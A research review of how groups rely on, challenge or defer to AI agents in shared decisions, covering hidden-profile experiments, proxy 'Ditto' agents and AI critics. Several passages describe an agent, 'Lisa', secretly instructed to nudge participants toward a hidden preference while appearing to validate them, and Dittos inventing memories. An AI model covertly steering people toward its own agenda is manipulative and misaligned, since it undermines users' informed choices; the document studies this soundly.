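Teams without AI did about as well as guessing would have. Teams with a fully informed chatbot did much better, but could have solved the task just by copying it. The partly informed chatbot tests overreliance better because it always recommended a wrong candidate. Teams followed its recommendation 41% of the time, though some would have chosen the same candidate anyway. Without AI, 72% of teams picked one of the three wrong candidates, or about 24% for each if they spread their choices evenly.

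These teams were also quite selective, following right recommendations 79% of the time and wrong ones 41% of the time. That gap is much wider than among Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers, but the tasks are too different for a proper comparison. Zercher and colleagues also didn't test anyone who used the chatbot alone. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that teams accept whatever a chatbot recommends.

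The partly informed chatbot gave its teams a wrong recommendation but true facts that they needed. The best strategy was to ignore the recommendation and combine the chatbot's facts with the members' own. These teams questioned the chatbot and had it repeat its information more often than teams with a fully informed one did. They also talked a lot about the facts that only the chatbot had. Yet 24 of the 28 teams chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred before the discussion. All eight teams that got the answer right included someone who had preferred the right candidate from the start.

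Zercher and colleagues think this happened because nobody could confirm the facts that only the chatbot had. People tend to doubt information that only one member of a group has, and in the recordings, teams seemed more surprised by such facts when they came from the chatbot than from a person. Teams also trusted the partly informed chatbot less, rating it 3.2 out of 5, against 3.5 for the fully informed one.

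The explanation is plausible, but participants rated their trust after the discussion, so they may have trusted the chatbot less because its recommendation seemed wrong. Doubting an unconfirmed fact from a chatbot is also reasonable in everyday life, since chatbots sometimes make things up. Teams with the partly informed chatbot also had two people instead of three, which may have changed the discussion in other ways.

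The experiment suggests that group members may defer to their own and each other's first impressions more than to the AI. This helps a group when the AI is wrong and the first impressions are right, but not when both are wrong, as they usually were here.

Getting more facts into the discussion may not be enough to fix this. In a master's thesis from Taiwan, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) gave a hidden profile task to groups of three people and an AI agent in a text chat. Depending on the group, the agent asked questions to draw out unshared facts, pulled together what people had said, did both, or didn't intervene.

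The groups whose agent didn't intervene made the most accurate decisions. The agent that only asked questions got people to reveal more unshared facts, but their decisions got worse and they felt less in control of them. Hsu attributes this to overload, because people had more information to handle and no help combining it. Participants found the agent that only pulled information together helpful, but it didn't improve their decisions. The agent that did both worked better than the separate effects would predict, though still not as well as not intervening.

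Hsu also lists people's initial preferences for the right answer as a possible influence on the results. In the experiment by Zercher and colleagues, teams without a fully informed chatbot rarely succeeded unless at least one member initially preferred the right answer. If the groups with a silent agent happened to include more of these people, those groups would have had an advantage unrelated to the agent.

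## What happens when an AI agent speaks as a member of the group?

An AI agent can join a discussion much as a colleague would, with a name, a voice and opinions. The people in the meeting then have to decide, in front of each other, how to treat it and whether to believe it. Someone alone with a chatbot, by contrast, can cut it off or close the window without anyone knowing.

### Standing in for an absent colleague

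*Dittos* (Leong, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that attend a meeting for someone who can't be there. A Ditto looks and sounds like the absent person and has some knowledge about them. Ten groups (39 people) from a large technology company held meetings with a Ditto and with a "Delegate", an agent that didn't resemble the absent person. The researchers used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is automatic.

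The Dittos showed promise in creating a sense of presence and trust and in informing decisions, but the meetings also raised problems of etiquette, professional reputation and accountability. *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025) describes the results more strongly, as a significant improvement in how participants perceived presence, trust and decision-making. Because there were only ten groups, the original phrase "early evidence" seems more suitable.

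*IRL Dittos* (2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes the earlier research on Dittos and lists "users' hesitancy to challenge AI decisions" among the problems with these systems. The meetings are weak evidence for such a general claim, because people may hold back from contradicting a Ditto for reasons that have little to do with AI.

Suppose a Ditto of a colleague called Maria tells a meeting that a product can't launch before June. Someone who doubts this may say nothing because the AI seems well informed, which would be deference to the AI. But they may also stay silent because they assume that the claim came from Maria herself and that she usually knows, or because they expect her to hear about the meeting and don't want to seem rude. Only the first reason would apply to a chatbot that doesn't represent a colleague.

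Comparing the Ditto with the Delegate helps a little to separate these reasons. If the hidden operator performed equally well in both roles, any extra trust in the Ditto probably came from its resemblance to the colleague. Cutrell, Tang and colleagues (2026), in a position paper also called *Dittos*, cite the 2024 study in arguing that people may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant, even when the same AI system produces both. They worry that a Ditto may be more persuasive than the AI behind it warrants. In their laboratory, Dittos have invented memories and confidently said things the real person never would.

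Courtesy may matter more in practice than in a single test meeting, because Cutrell and colleagues want a Ditto to report back to the person it represents. A clearer experiment would have a Ditto, a generic assistant and the real colleague make the same doubtful statement, and would vary whether the colleague would later see a record of the meeting. If people objected less only when the colleague would see the record, that would suggest they were holding back out of courtesy.

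An agent may be easy to ignore when no colleague backs it. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) argues that people don't grant AI agents the social authority needed to change their behaviour. It cites a study in which participants liked talking to an agent and told it their frustrations, but the agent failed to get people who talked too much to make room for others. People may still accept an agent's ideas, because accepting a suggestion about a project is much less uncomfortable than accepting that you talk too much.

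### A voice agent with a hidden preference

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that represented nobody. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video calls with "Lisa", a cartoon-like agent that used GPT-4o to listen and speak. Sixteen participants were students and 20 were professionals. Half had never used a voice-based generative AI.

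Each pair played consultants to a fictional high school in three discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes each. They proposed signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship, and then a layout for a school on Mars. Every pair tried three arrangements, one per discussion, and the researchers varied which arrangement went with which topic.

| | At the table | At the edge | In private rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
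| Where Lisa appeared | Beside the participants, equally prominent | Outside the circle and smaller, until invited in | In a separate room for each participant |
| What Lisa heard | The whole discussion | The whole discussion | Only the private conversation |
| How Lisa could join in | Spoke during silences or raised a hand with an audible ping | Raised a hand silently, and could speak once invited in | Talked one-to-one with whoever entered |
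| What participants controlled | No buttons, so they had to manage Lisa by talking | A button to invite Lisa in or send it out | When to enter and leave the room |

The researchers gave each participant a preference and asked them not to state it outright. One person in each pair had a flexible preference and the other a strong one. On the Mars task, the flexible participant leaned towards gyms and mental health spaces, while their partner strongly favoured science labs. The participants didn't know that Lisa also had a preference, for cultural and creative spaces, and instructions to nudge them towards it.

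None of the topics had a correct answer, so the study concerns influence rather than overreliance. Johnson and colleagues classified the turns people took in the discussions, compared the patterns, and added questionnaires and interviews. They don't report how often a pair's final recommendation matched Lisa's preference, which would have been the most direct measure of influence.

### Challenging the agent in front of a partner

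Pairs openly disagreed with Lisa, the AI agent, whether it was at the table or at the edge. They asked it to clarify its claims, pointed out problems and discussed its biases. Most of the direct disagreements came from the person with the strong preference, and once that person had objected, the other often began to question Lisa too. One participant felt no need to placate Lisa because "she's not at an equal footing in this conversation".

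Participants also looked out for each other. Lisa tended to side with whoever dominated the discussion, usually the person with the strong preference, because it based its replies on what it had heard. That person often responded by softening their position or steering Lisa towards their partner's view. One of these participants said they had worried that their partner would feel crowded out by "me and this AI thing".

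Yet participants also admitted that they interrupted Lisa less than they would have liked, because they were used to hearing people out in a group. They said they were more polite to it than they would have been in a private room, and one explained that their partner was watching and that people are "afraid of the judgment of other humans". This differs from the politeness that Nass and colleagues reported in people who were alone with a computer, because these participants knew that Lisa wouldn't be offended but thought their partner might disapprove.

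A second person adds another possible challenger but also an audience, which can inhibit both people. Suppose someone alone would challenge a dubious suggestion 30% of the time. If two people each did so independently, at least one would speak up 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. The pair would challenge it less often than one person alone only if having an audience cut each person's rate from 30% to below about 16%. These numbers are invented, and partners don't really decide independently, but they show how people can feel inhibited and still challenge an agent more often as a pair than either would alone.

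Participants may also have been wrong about how blunt they would be in private. When they used the private rooms, they rarely argued with Lisa, because they could just leave. Someone who left over a bad suggestion had rejected it without voicing a disagreement that researchers could count. So the larger number of open disagreements in the shared arrangements doesn't necessarily mean that people rejected more of Lisa's suggestions there.

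### Giving an agent the floor

Politeness also gave Lisa more chances to speak. When it raised a hand at the table, pairs felt free to finish their thought first, but they rarely ignored it completely. One participant said they treated Lisa as a third co-worker and followed "normal coworker norms". Another said they were too absorbed in the conversation to think of Lisa as a person, but felt they should listen to it during lulls.

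Some pairs who already agreed with each other still asked Lisa for a "sanity check". Checking a plan with a neutral expert may be useful, but Lisa had a preference to promote, and each request gave it another opportunity to do so.

Politeness can't explain all of these invitations, because the software also prompted Lisa to take part. Lisa could speak after three seconds of silence, and it automatically raised its hand if it hadn't spoken for more than two minutes. The researchers had also introduced Lisa as an agent with some knowledge of youth culture, so the group had a sensible reason to ask its opinion about a school. A quieter agent with no relevant knowledge might have received fewer invitations.

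At the table, once the partners agreed with each other, they quickly dismissed any further objection from Lisa. "We're just like, well, who cares?" one partner said.

### The social cost of sending an agent away

When Lisa sat at the edge, people could keep it out of the discussion entirely. Most pairs agreed on a strategy before bringing it in, but many invited it earlier than planned because its raised hand made them curious. Most then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when visibly frustrated with it.

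Johnson and colleagues think that pairs avoided removing Lisa because doing so could cause friction. When one participant removed it, their partner asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" The participant gave in, saying in effect that they didn't want Lisa there but their partner could invite it back. Removing Lisa took only one click, but whoever did it might have to justify the decision to a partner who found Lisa useful.

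Removing Lisa only when both partners want it gone favours keeping the agent. If each partner independently wants it gone half the time, it will stay three quarters of the time, even if neither trusts it much.

Some participants gave reasons that were less social. One said removing Lisa "didn't really feel worth it", and another said its presence didn't feel like an interruption. They may have kept Lisa because it did little harm, or because they were confident they could manage it by talking. The interviews suggest that social friction mattered, but they don't show how much of the reluctance it explains.

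The option to send Lisa away sometimes led to longer arguments. Even when the partners already agreed with each other, assertive participants often spent several turns trying to win Lisa over before giving up and removing it. In one discussion about Mars, a participant got Lisa to explain Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a theory that puts survival before creativity. The participant's partner then argued for science labs first. Lisa said this made "total sense" but went on to argue that cultural and creative spaces were key to long-term purpose. Similarly, GPT-4 tended to sound agreeable in the consultants' study while keeping its conclusion.

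### What private access hides

The pattern of turns addressed to Lisa or about it was statistically very different in the private rooms from the pattern in either shared arrangement. Pairs usually decided together what to ask, and often split the questions between them. They then returned to the main room and summarised the answers. Participants treated Lisa more like a tool than a member of the group, and each person brought back only what seemed relevant.

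The filter worked less well when Lisa agreed with people. In the discussion about global citizenship, Lisa's hidden aim was to promote systems thinking, the idea of humanity as one interconnected group. When a participant asked about cooking as a way to create kinship, Lisa praised the idea but didn't answer the question, and suggested that students trace a spice's journey around the world. In another pair, the partners had agreed to focus on cultural experiences. One took the idea of a Japanese tea ceremony to Lisa and came back talking about trade routes. Trade then shaped the rest of the pair's conversation.

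Johnson and colleagues conclude that Lisa's influence went unnoticed because it looked like validation. Their examples show persuasively how this can happen, but not that anyone was misled. A participant may have welcomed the idea of trade routes because it improved the course, and might have welcomed it just as much after learning of Lisa's preference. Telling participants about the preference afterwards and asking whether they still wanted to keep the idea would have helped to show whether they had been misled.

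Other research also suggests that agreement makes people less wary. Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were especially likely to stick with a wrong answer when one AI had confirmed it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them, whether it was a person or an LLM. But their final donations were no different after advice from an LLM, advice from a person or no advice at all, so an adviser can seem trustworthy without having much effect on what people do.

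Private access was also a problem because partners heard about Lisa's answers second-hand. People often reported only the parts that supported their own position, and sometimes presented Lisa as agreeing with them when that might not have been true. A partner could have heard the whole answer at the table and objected to it, but with private rooms, challenging Lisa's supposed opinion meant challenging the other person's account of it.

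The rooms also made some discussions more competitive. In one pair, each partner separately asked Lisa for help against the other, and one wanted an argument that would "destroy their reasoning". A participant in another pair said they had gone to Lisa to find points for their own argument instead of collaborating. Competition might still expose weak ideas if each partner attacks what the other brings back, but it gives people little reason to question an answer that supports their own side.

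### Vigilance, effort and perceived influence

The questionnaires give some support to the idea that sharing an agent keeps people alert, but only for the 18 participants with strong preferences, who reported the least social loafing when Lisa was at the table. The difference is borderline. The paper gives a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but its test statistic (5.76, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.056, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

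The same participants said they paid more attention to whether Lisa's claims were valid when it was at the edge than when it was at the table or in the private rooms. They also said they looked for errors more when it was at the edge than in the private rooms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, with Lisa at the edge, people treated each of its contributions as something to inspect.

They also say that vigilance towards errors was lower in the private rooms than in the other arrangements, but their comparisons support this only for the edge, not for the table. Such a large difference between the two shared arrangements is puzzling, because most pairs brought Lisa in from the edge early and left it in. Inviting Lisa in may have made people more critical, or the difference may be due to chance. Participants rated their vigilance at the end of the two-hour session, so they had to remember how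 careful they had been in each discussion.

People with flexible preferences reported no clear differences in loafing or vigilance, but they found the discussion more mentally demanding with Lisa at the table than at the edge. Johnson and colleagues aren't sure why, but think it may be because Lisa kept reinforcing the partner's view, so these participants had to follow Lisa's arguments while feeling outnumbered.

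The researchers also suggest that entering a discussion with a firm view may protect people from disengaging. That is plausible, but these results don't test it directly, because the comparisons are between the three arrangements within each role, not between people with strong and flexible preferences. A firm view could also help someone resist an agent without helping them recognise when it is right.

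Participants rated Lisa's influence on the final decision from 0 to 100, and their ratings did not clearly differ between arrangements. With only 18 pairs, the study could have missed a moderate difference. We would also expect similar ratings if people in the private rooms failed to notice some of Lisa's steering. The ratings therefore can't establish that Lisa had equal influence in all three arrangements, or that it had more in the private rooms.

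### Does sharing an agent make deference worse?

Johnson and colleagues give reasons why sharing an AI agent could either worsen or reduce the problems seen when people use one alone. In their introduction, they suggest that people in a group could become more reluctant to challenge the agent and think even less, because they have limited time, may leave the work to each other, and may not want to spoil the mood. In their discussion, they suggest that collaboration could reduce the risks of persuasion and disengagement, because partners can question the agent together.

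The study supports parts of both arguments but doesn't show which is right, because nobody completed a task alone with Lisa. The private rooms are not a substitute for solitary use, because people entered them with questions they had often agreed on with their partner and knew they would have to report back. Someone working alone doesn't have to persuade a partner, but also lacks one who might notice that the conversation has drifted to trade routes.

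The arrangements also differed in several ways that could have changed Lisa's influence. In the private rooms, Lisa was out of the group's sight, people had more control, and Lisa hadn't heard the main discussion. For example, an agent given only one person's side of an argument may agree with that person more. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of Lisa's presence and control.

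The participants also knew each other, because the researchers wanted them to be more familiar with their partner than with Lisa. Friends may feel freer than strangers to say that an agent is talking nonsense. Colleagues who have to keep working together may be more cautious, especially if one manages the other. A larger group would have more possible sceptics but also more people watching.

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment that did test people both alone and in a group. Participants did a task alone, talked for ten minutes in a text chat, and then did the task alone again. Some of the groups of three included AI teammates with a supportive or contrarian manner. But the researchers didn't tell participants that any teammates might be AI, so the experiment can't show how people treat an agent they recognise as AI.

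### Agents that help a group without taking sides

Private and shared access may differ less when an agent has no view to promote. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three on a hidden-profile task about hiring. An LLM messaged each member privately in some groups and wrote to the whole group in others, while the rest had no LLM. Groups couldn't succeed by copying the LLM because it didn't have the correct answer.

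Both kinds of help worked. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% without the LLM to 56.5% with it. Participants found the agent easier to use when it wrote to the whole group. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether groups would have resisted a wrong recommendation, because the agent helped people share facts and didn't advise them what to choose.

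A larger experiment found less benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) put 1,475 people into 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event, again with facts divided among the members. A GPT-4o facilitator increased information sharing, mainly by getting the least engaged members to participate more. If an AI in the group simply encouraged loafing, we would expect the opposite. But neither GPT-4o nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decisions.

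### When several agents join

AI agents' influence may also grow over time and with the number of agents. In the experiments reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people and LLM agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, they worked in random pairs, then saw their partner's description and how closely it matched their own. People were reluctant to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance gradually faded as the agents' wording became more like the rest of the group's.

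When agents made up a third of the group, they contributed about 61% of the words in its final vocabulary. People also moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards people's. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the pattern seemed to reverse, but there were too few agents to be sure.

The researchers then told some agents to stick more firmly to their own wording. The group agreed less in the end but adopted more of the agents' ideas. These agents influenced the ideas behind the descriptions much more than the words.

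The game had no correct answer and the goal was to match a partner, so giving in wasn't a mistake. The agents also had an advantage that Lisa lacked. They all came from the same model and began with similar descriptions, so a person who met several of them would hear much the same thing from apparently separate partners. A single agent in a meeting wouldn't have this advantage, but agents sent by several absent colleagues might.

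## What gets people to question AI output?

A good remedy for overreliance makes people reject more of an AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Suppose someone answers 100 yes/no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. They accept 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so they get 82 questions right. A warning label then makes them more suspicious of every answer, and both rates fall by 20 percentage points. Their overreliance drops from 70% to 50%, but they now get only 70 questions right because they also reject more of the AI's right answers.

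Remedies also take time and patience. Paying people to be right helped only somewhat in the puzzle and film experiments, so most researchers have instead tried changing what people see and do.

### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists do the same job. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on AI advice in 2021. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

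Having people answer before they see the AI's answer can also make them think, because it gives them something to compare it with, but it isn't enough on its own. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on predicting re-arrest, it made no clear difference to accuracy. The psychology students who talked with a persuasive AI had also answered first, with 95% confidence on average, and in one condition two thirds of them still gave up a right answer.

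Ghosh and colleagues tested forced reflection with generative AI. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, an AI had produced a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted one error in each of three plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts repeated these errors.

Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, did a short exercise, and then rated it again. One group chose a step in the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed about the project. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

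Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Combining the exercises didn't help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that chose safeguards by asking users might pick the weaker one. Perhaps the question about assumptions worked better because it made people compare the plan with the task, whereas people can imagine a step failing without noticing that the step was wrong to begin with.

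The abstract reports lower overreliance but doesn't mention underreliance. Two of the plans had no planted error, and the remedy would be less impressive if it made people reject those too.

After their experiment on writing about a short story, Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler way to prompt reflection. They built a text editor in which writers paste any AI output they consult. As they write, bars at the side show how closely their draft matches that output in features such as wording and structure.

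Only four students tested the editor. One tried to lower the bars, while another looked at them and decided there was room to rely on the AI more. The editor seems to make people aware of how much they borrow, but it doesn't show whether what they borrow is correct. A writer could lower the bars by rephrasing a false claim, or raise them by keeping a true one.

The form of the AI's help may matter more. In the earlier experiment, a complete AI answer made people's writing more similar to the AI's on three of four measures, while a bullet-point outline did so on only one. But the outline came with a different task, and people who write their own sentences can still take all their ideas from an AI.

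### Showing doubt, showing sources or staying silent

A chatbot could help people decide what to check by saying when it is unsure. Welzel and Vincent cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with something like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording.

Such hedges are useful only if they come mostly with wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and hedges on 70% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 92% of the time and its hedged ones 36%, so users can use the hedges to decide which answers to check. If it hedged equally often on right and wrong answers, hedged and unhedged answers would both be right 80% of the time, and the hedges would only make people more suspicious.

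Getting an LLM to hedge in the right places is difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that an LLM's uncertainty is harder to compute than a predictive model's. Training can also make LLMs sound more confident, because the people who rate their answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

Links to sources seem promising too. Kim and colleagues also found that clickable sources, unlike explanations, encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. People can check an answer against its source, although chatbots sometimes invent sources.

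An AI can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Suppose an AI would be wrong on 10 of 100 questions but abstains on six of those. If users accept 80% of the wrong answers they receive, they accept about three errors instead of eight. Their overreliance is still 80%, but the AI gives them fewer wrong answers. However, they have to answer the six questions themselves.

That calculation assumes people treat the remaining advice as they did before. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in an experiment where 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, they chose an option, saw advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in advance, and could then change their choice. The AI always advised some participants. It told the others that it would advise only when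 its input was likely to help, and then declined twice between the third and sixth decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

| Accepted the AI's advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highest (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The difference in the second row could be chance. In the first row, abstention seems to have kept people from accepting advice less often. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for those who always got advice and rose from 61% to 67% for those whose AI sometimes abstained.

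Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people because they must keep weighing it against their own view. The self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes declined to give advice. But the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so something else probably matters more.

The experiment is evidence that abstention can reduce underreliance among people who consider themselves experts. Because the AI's advice was always sound, the experiment couldn't test whether abstention also made these people easier to mislead. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a useful system would abstain when it was likely to be wrong.

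### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

Forced reflection, hedges and abstention all still leave people to decide whether an AI's advice is good, which they do badly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people judge the case instead of the advice. Their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, works like this:

1. A person and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
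2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the first person and the AI are both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. A second person reviews only the 38 cases where they disagree and gets 70% of these right, which adds 26.6 correct answers. The total is 82.6 correct answers, better than either the AI or one person alone. A majority vote between two people and the AI would give the same result, but the second person would have to review all 100 cases.

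Real errors are not independent, so Berger and colleagues tried the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest, and most of the AI systems were predictive models. The researchers simulated the method by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

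| | Confirmation tree compared with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 4.45 percentage points higher |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 10.4 points higher |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 11.9 points lower |
| Cases that needed a second person | 22% to 49%, depending on the dataset |

The method was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 points. It improved accuracy by reducing underreliance, but it also increased overreliance. The net effect was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the differences in the table stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the method would beat ordinary advice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

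The disagreements with the AI explain these results. People who got advice mostly stuck to their own view. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so a second person often repeats the AI's mistake without having seen its answer.

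On average, there were about 34 disagreements in every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of them and wrong in about 13. At those rates, the second person would settle about 21 of the 34 correctly, no better than always siding with the AI. The method was more accurate than the AI alone in some datasets. It also means a person approves every final answer without influence from the AI, which may matter for legal or ethical reasons even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

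The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so the method needs roughly seven extra human judgements for each extra right answer. That may be worthwhile for cancer screening but not for sorting email. The results also depend on the second person's skill. When the first person had middling skill, the method beat ordinary advice by 9.7 points if a high performer settled the disagreements, but did 3.3 points worse if a low performer did. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest saving senior staff for the disagreements.

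A live test might turn out differently, because someone called in only for disagreements knows that the case is contested. The method also needs answers that clearly match or differ, such as yes or no. A ten-page market analysis is hard to compare with a person's own rough notes.

### An AI that argues with the AI

Groups have long used a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people in this role struggle to argue for things they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial. They may also worry about their place in the group, which isn't an issue when an LLM plays the role.

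*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction, saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and then predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

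The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp, a predictive model, a weakness by training it on data that included no Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no critic, and the rest had one of four critics based on GPT-3.5. Each critic argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. Two of them only asked three questions at the start, while the other two joined the discussion. After each message, the LLM checked whether the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the prediction or view it was arguing against. If so, it challenged the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

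| Critic's target | Questions at the start only | Joined the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | Perhaps more acceptance of right predictions (p = 0.062) | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| The group's majority view | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Of the four critics, only the interactive one that challenged RiskComp clearly improved accuracy, which Chiang and colleagues take as a sign of more appropriate reliance. None of the four significantly reduced acceptance of RiskComp's wrong predictions. Acceptance may have been lower with the two interactive critics than with the two that only asked opening questions, but the difference was borderline.

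Even the improvement in accuracy is weak evidence. If no critic had any effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. The critic helped least reliably with the defendants RiskComp most often got wrong.

Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 200 more words per discussion than groups without a critic. They didn't report a clearly higher workload, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also found their teammates' information less useful, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. But participants rated the interactive critics as more collaborative and of higher quality than the ones that only asked opening questions. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused some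 discomfort, even though it may have improved the groups' decisions.

The critics sometimes repeated themselves or asked about facts that nobody had, and some groups began to joke about them or ignore them. A newer LLM might do better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the agent that helped groups find the right job candidate also played devil's advocate, but it summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members too, so we can't tell which of these helped.

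### Dissent on behalf of a junior colleague

Sometimes a group already has a sceptic who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed an agent for this situation. (They are not the team that surveyed knowledge workers.) A junior member can send the agent a private message, which it rewrites and posts to the group as its own opinion. When it has no message to pass on, it posts its own counterarguments, so nobody can tell which objections came from a person.

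The team first tested the counterarguments without the private channel, in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose bonus depended on the seniors' opinion of them. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards safe choices and the junior towards a bolder one. About every eight messages, an agent using GPT-4o questioned the emerging consensus.

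People were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the agent took part. Juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 7. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But juniors felt only slightly safer about speaking up, and that change could be due to chance. One senior found the agent useful at first but later tended to ignore it.

The private channel had mixed results. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared it with counterarguments alone in 24 groups doing the same kind of task. Juniors who had the channel contributed more to the discussion, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, and found the task more demanding.

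This is surprising, because the channel was supposed to protect them. Perhaps it is discouraging to see colleagues dismiss your argument because they think it came from a machine. Using a secret channel may also remind people that they have something to hide. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time, so extra participation didn't give juniors much power.

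The juniors were disagreeing with their seniors, not with an AI's recommendation, and the choices had no correct answer. So the results can't show whether such an agent would help a team catch an AI's mistakes. They do suggest that it is easier to get an objection into the discussion than to get people to take it seriously.

### Does a critic restore human judgement?

In the experiment with RiskComp, groups that used the interactive AI critic probably weighed its arguments instead of just obeying a second machine. The critic argued against every RiskComp prediction, right or wrong, and RiskComp was right about 56% of the defendants overall. A group that always obeyed the critic would therefore have been right only 44% of the time, but the interactive version made groups more accurate.

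People would more easily defer to a critic that objected only some of the time, because its objections would seem to indicate real errors. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions, and a critic objects to 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones. People who reverse every answer the critic objects to will fix 12 errors and create 16, leaving them with 76 right answers. If they instead work through those 28 questions themselves and get 70% of them right, they will have about 84 right answers in total.

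The same critic can therefore make a team better or worse, depending on whether people accept its objections as correct or use them as a reason to check the answers. The critic also misses eight of the errors in this example, which is risky because people may assume that someone has checked those answers. This would be worse if the critic and the AI came from the same model and tended to miss the same errors.

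An experiment could test how people use a critic by having the critic raise both good and bad objections and recording everyone's answer before and after. If people accepted both kinds about equally often, they would just be deferring to the critic instead of the original AI.

### What a team can do

Team members can each write down their own answer and reason before anyone opens the AI's answer. The simulation by Berger and colleagues supports keeping judgements independent, at least for simple choices made mostly with predictive models. Extending this to a team that uses a chatbot in a live meeting is an inference. The notes would at least show whether the team agreed before it saw the AI's answer or only afterwards. They would also record junior members' views before senior members speak.

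The team can also name who checks what. This step is inferred from research on social loafing, which suggests that people work less hard when nobody can identify their contribution. "Maria will compare the revenue figures with the accounts by Thursday" is better than asking everyone to look out for AI mistakes. Maria's job is to find out whether the figures are right, so she doesn't have to play devil's advocate. She could start by listing what the AI assumed, which helped individuals in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. The others may relax once they know Maria is checking, so the team should also be clear about what she isn't checking.

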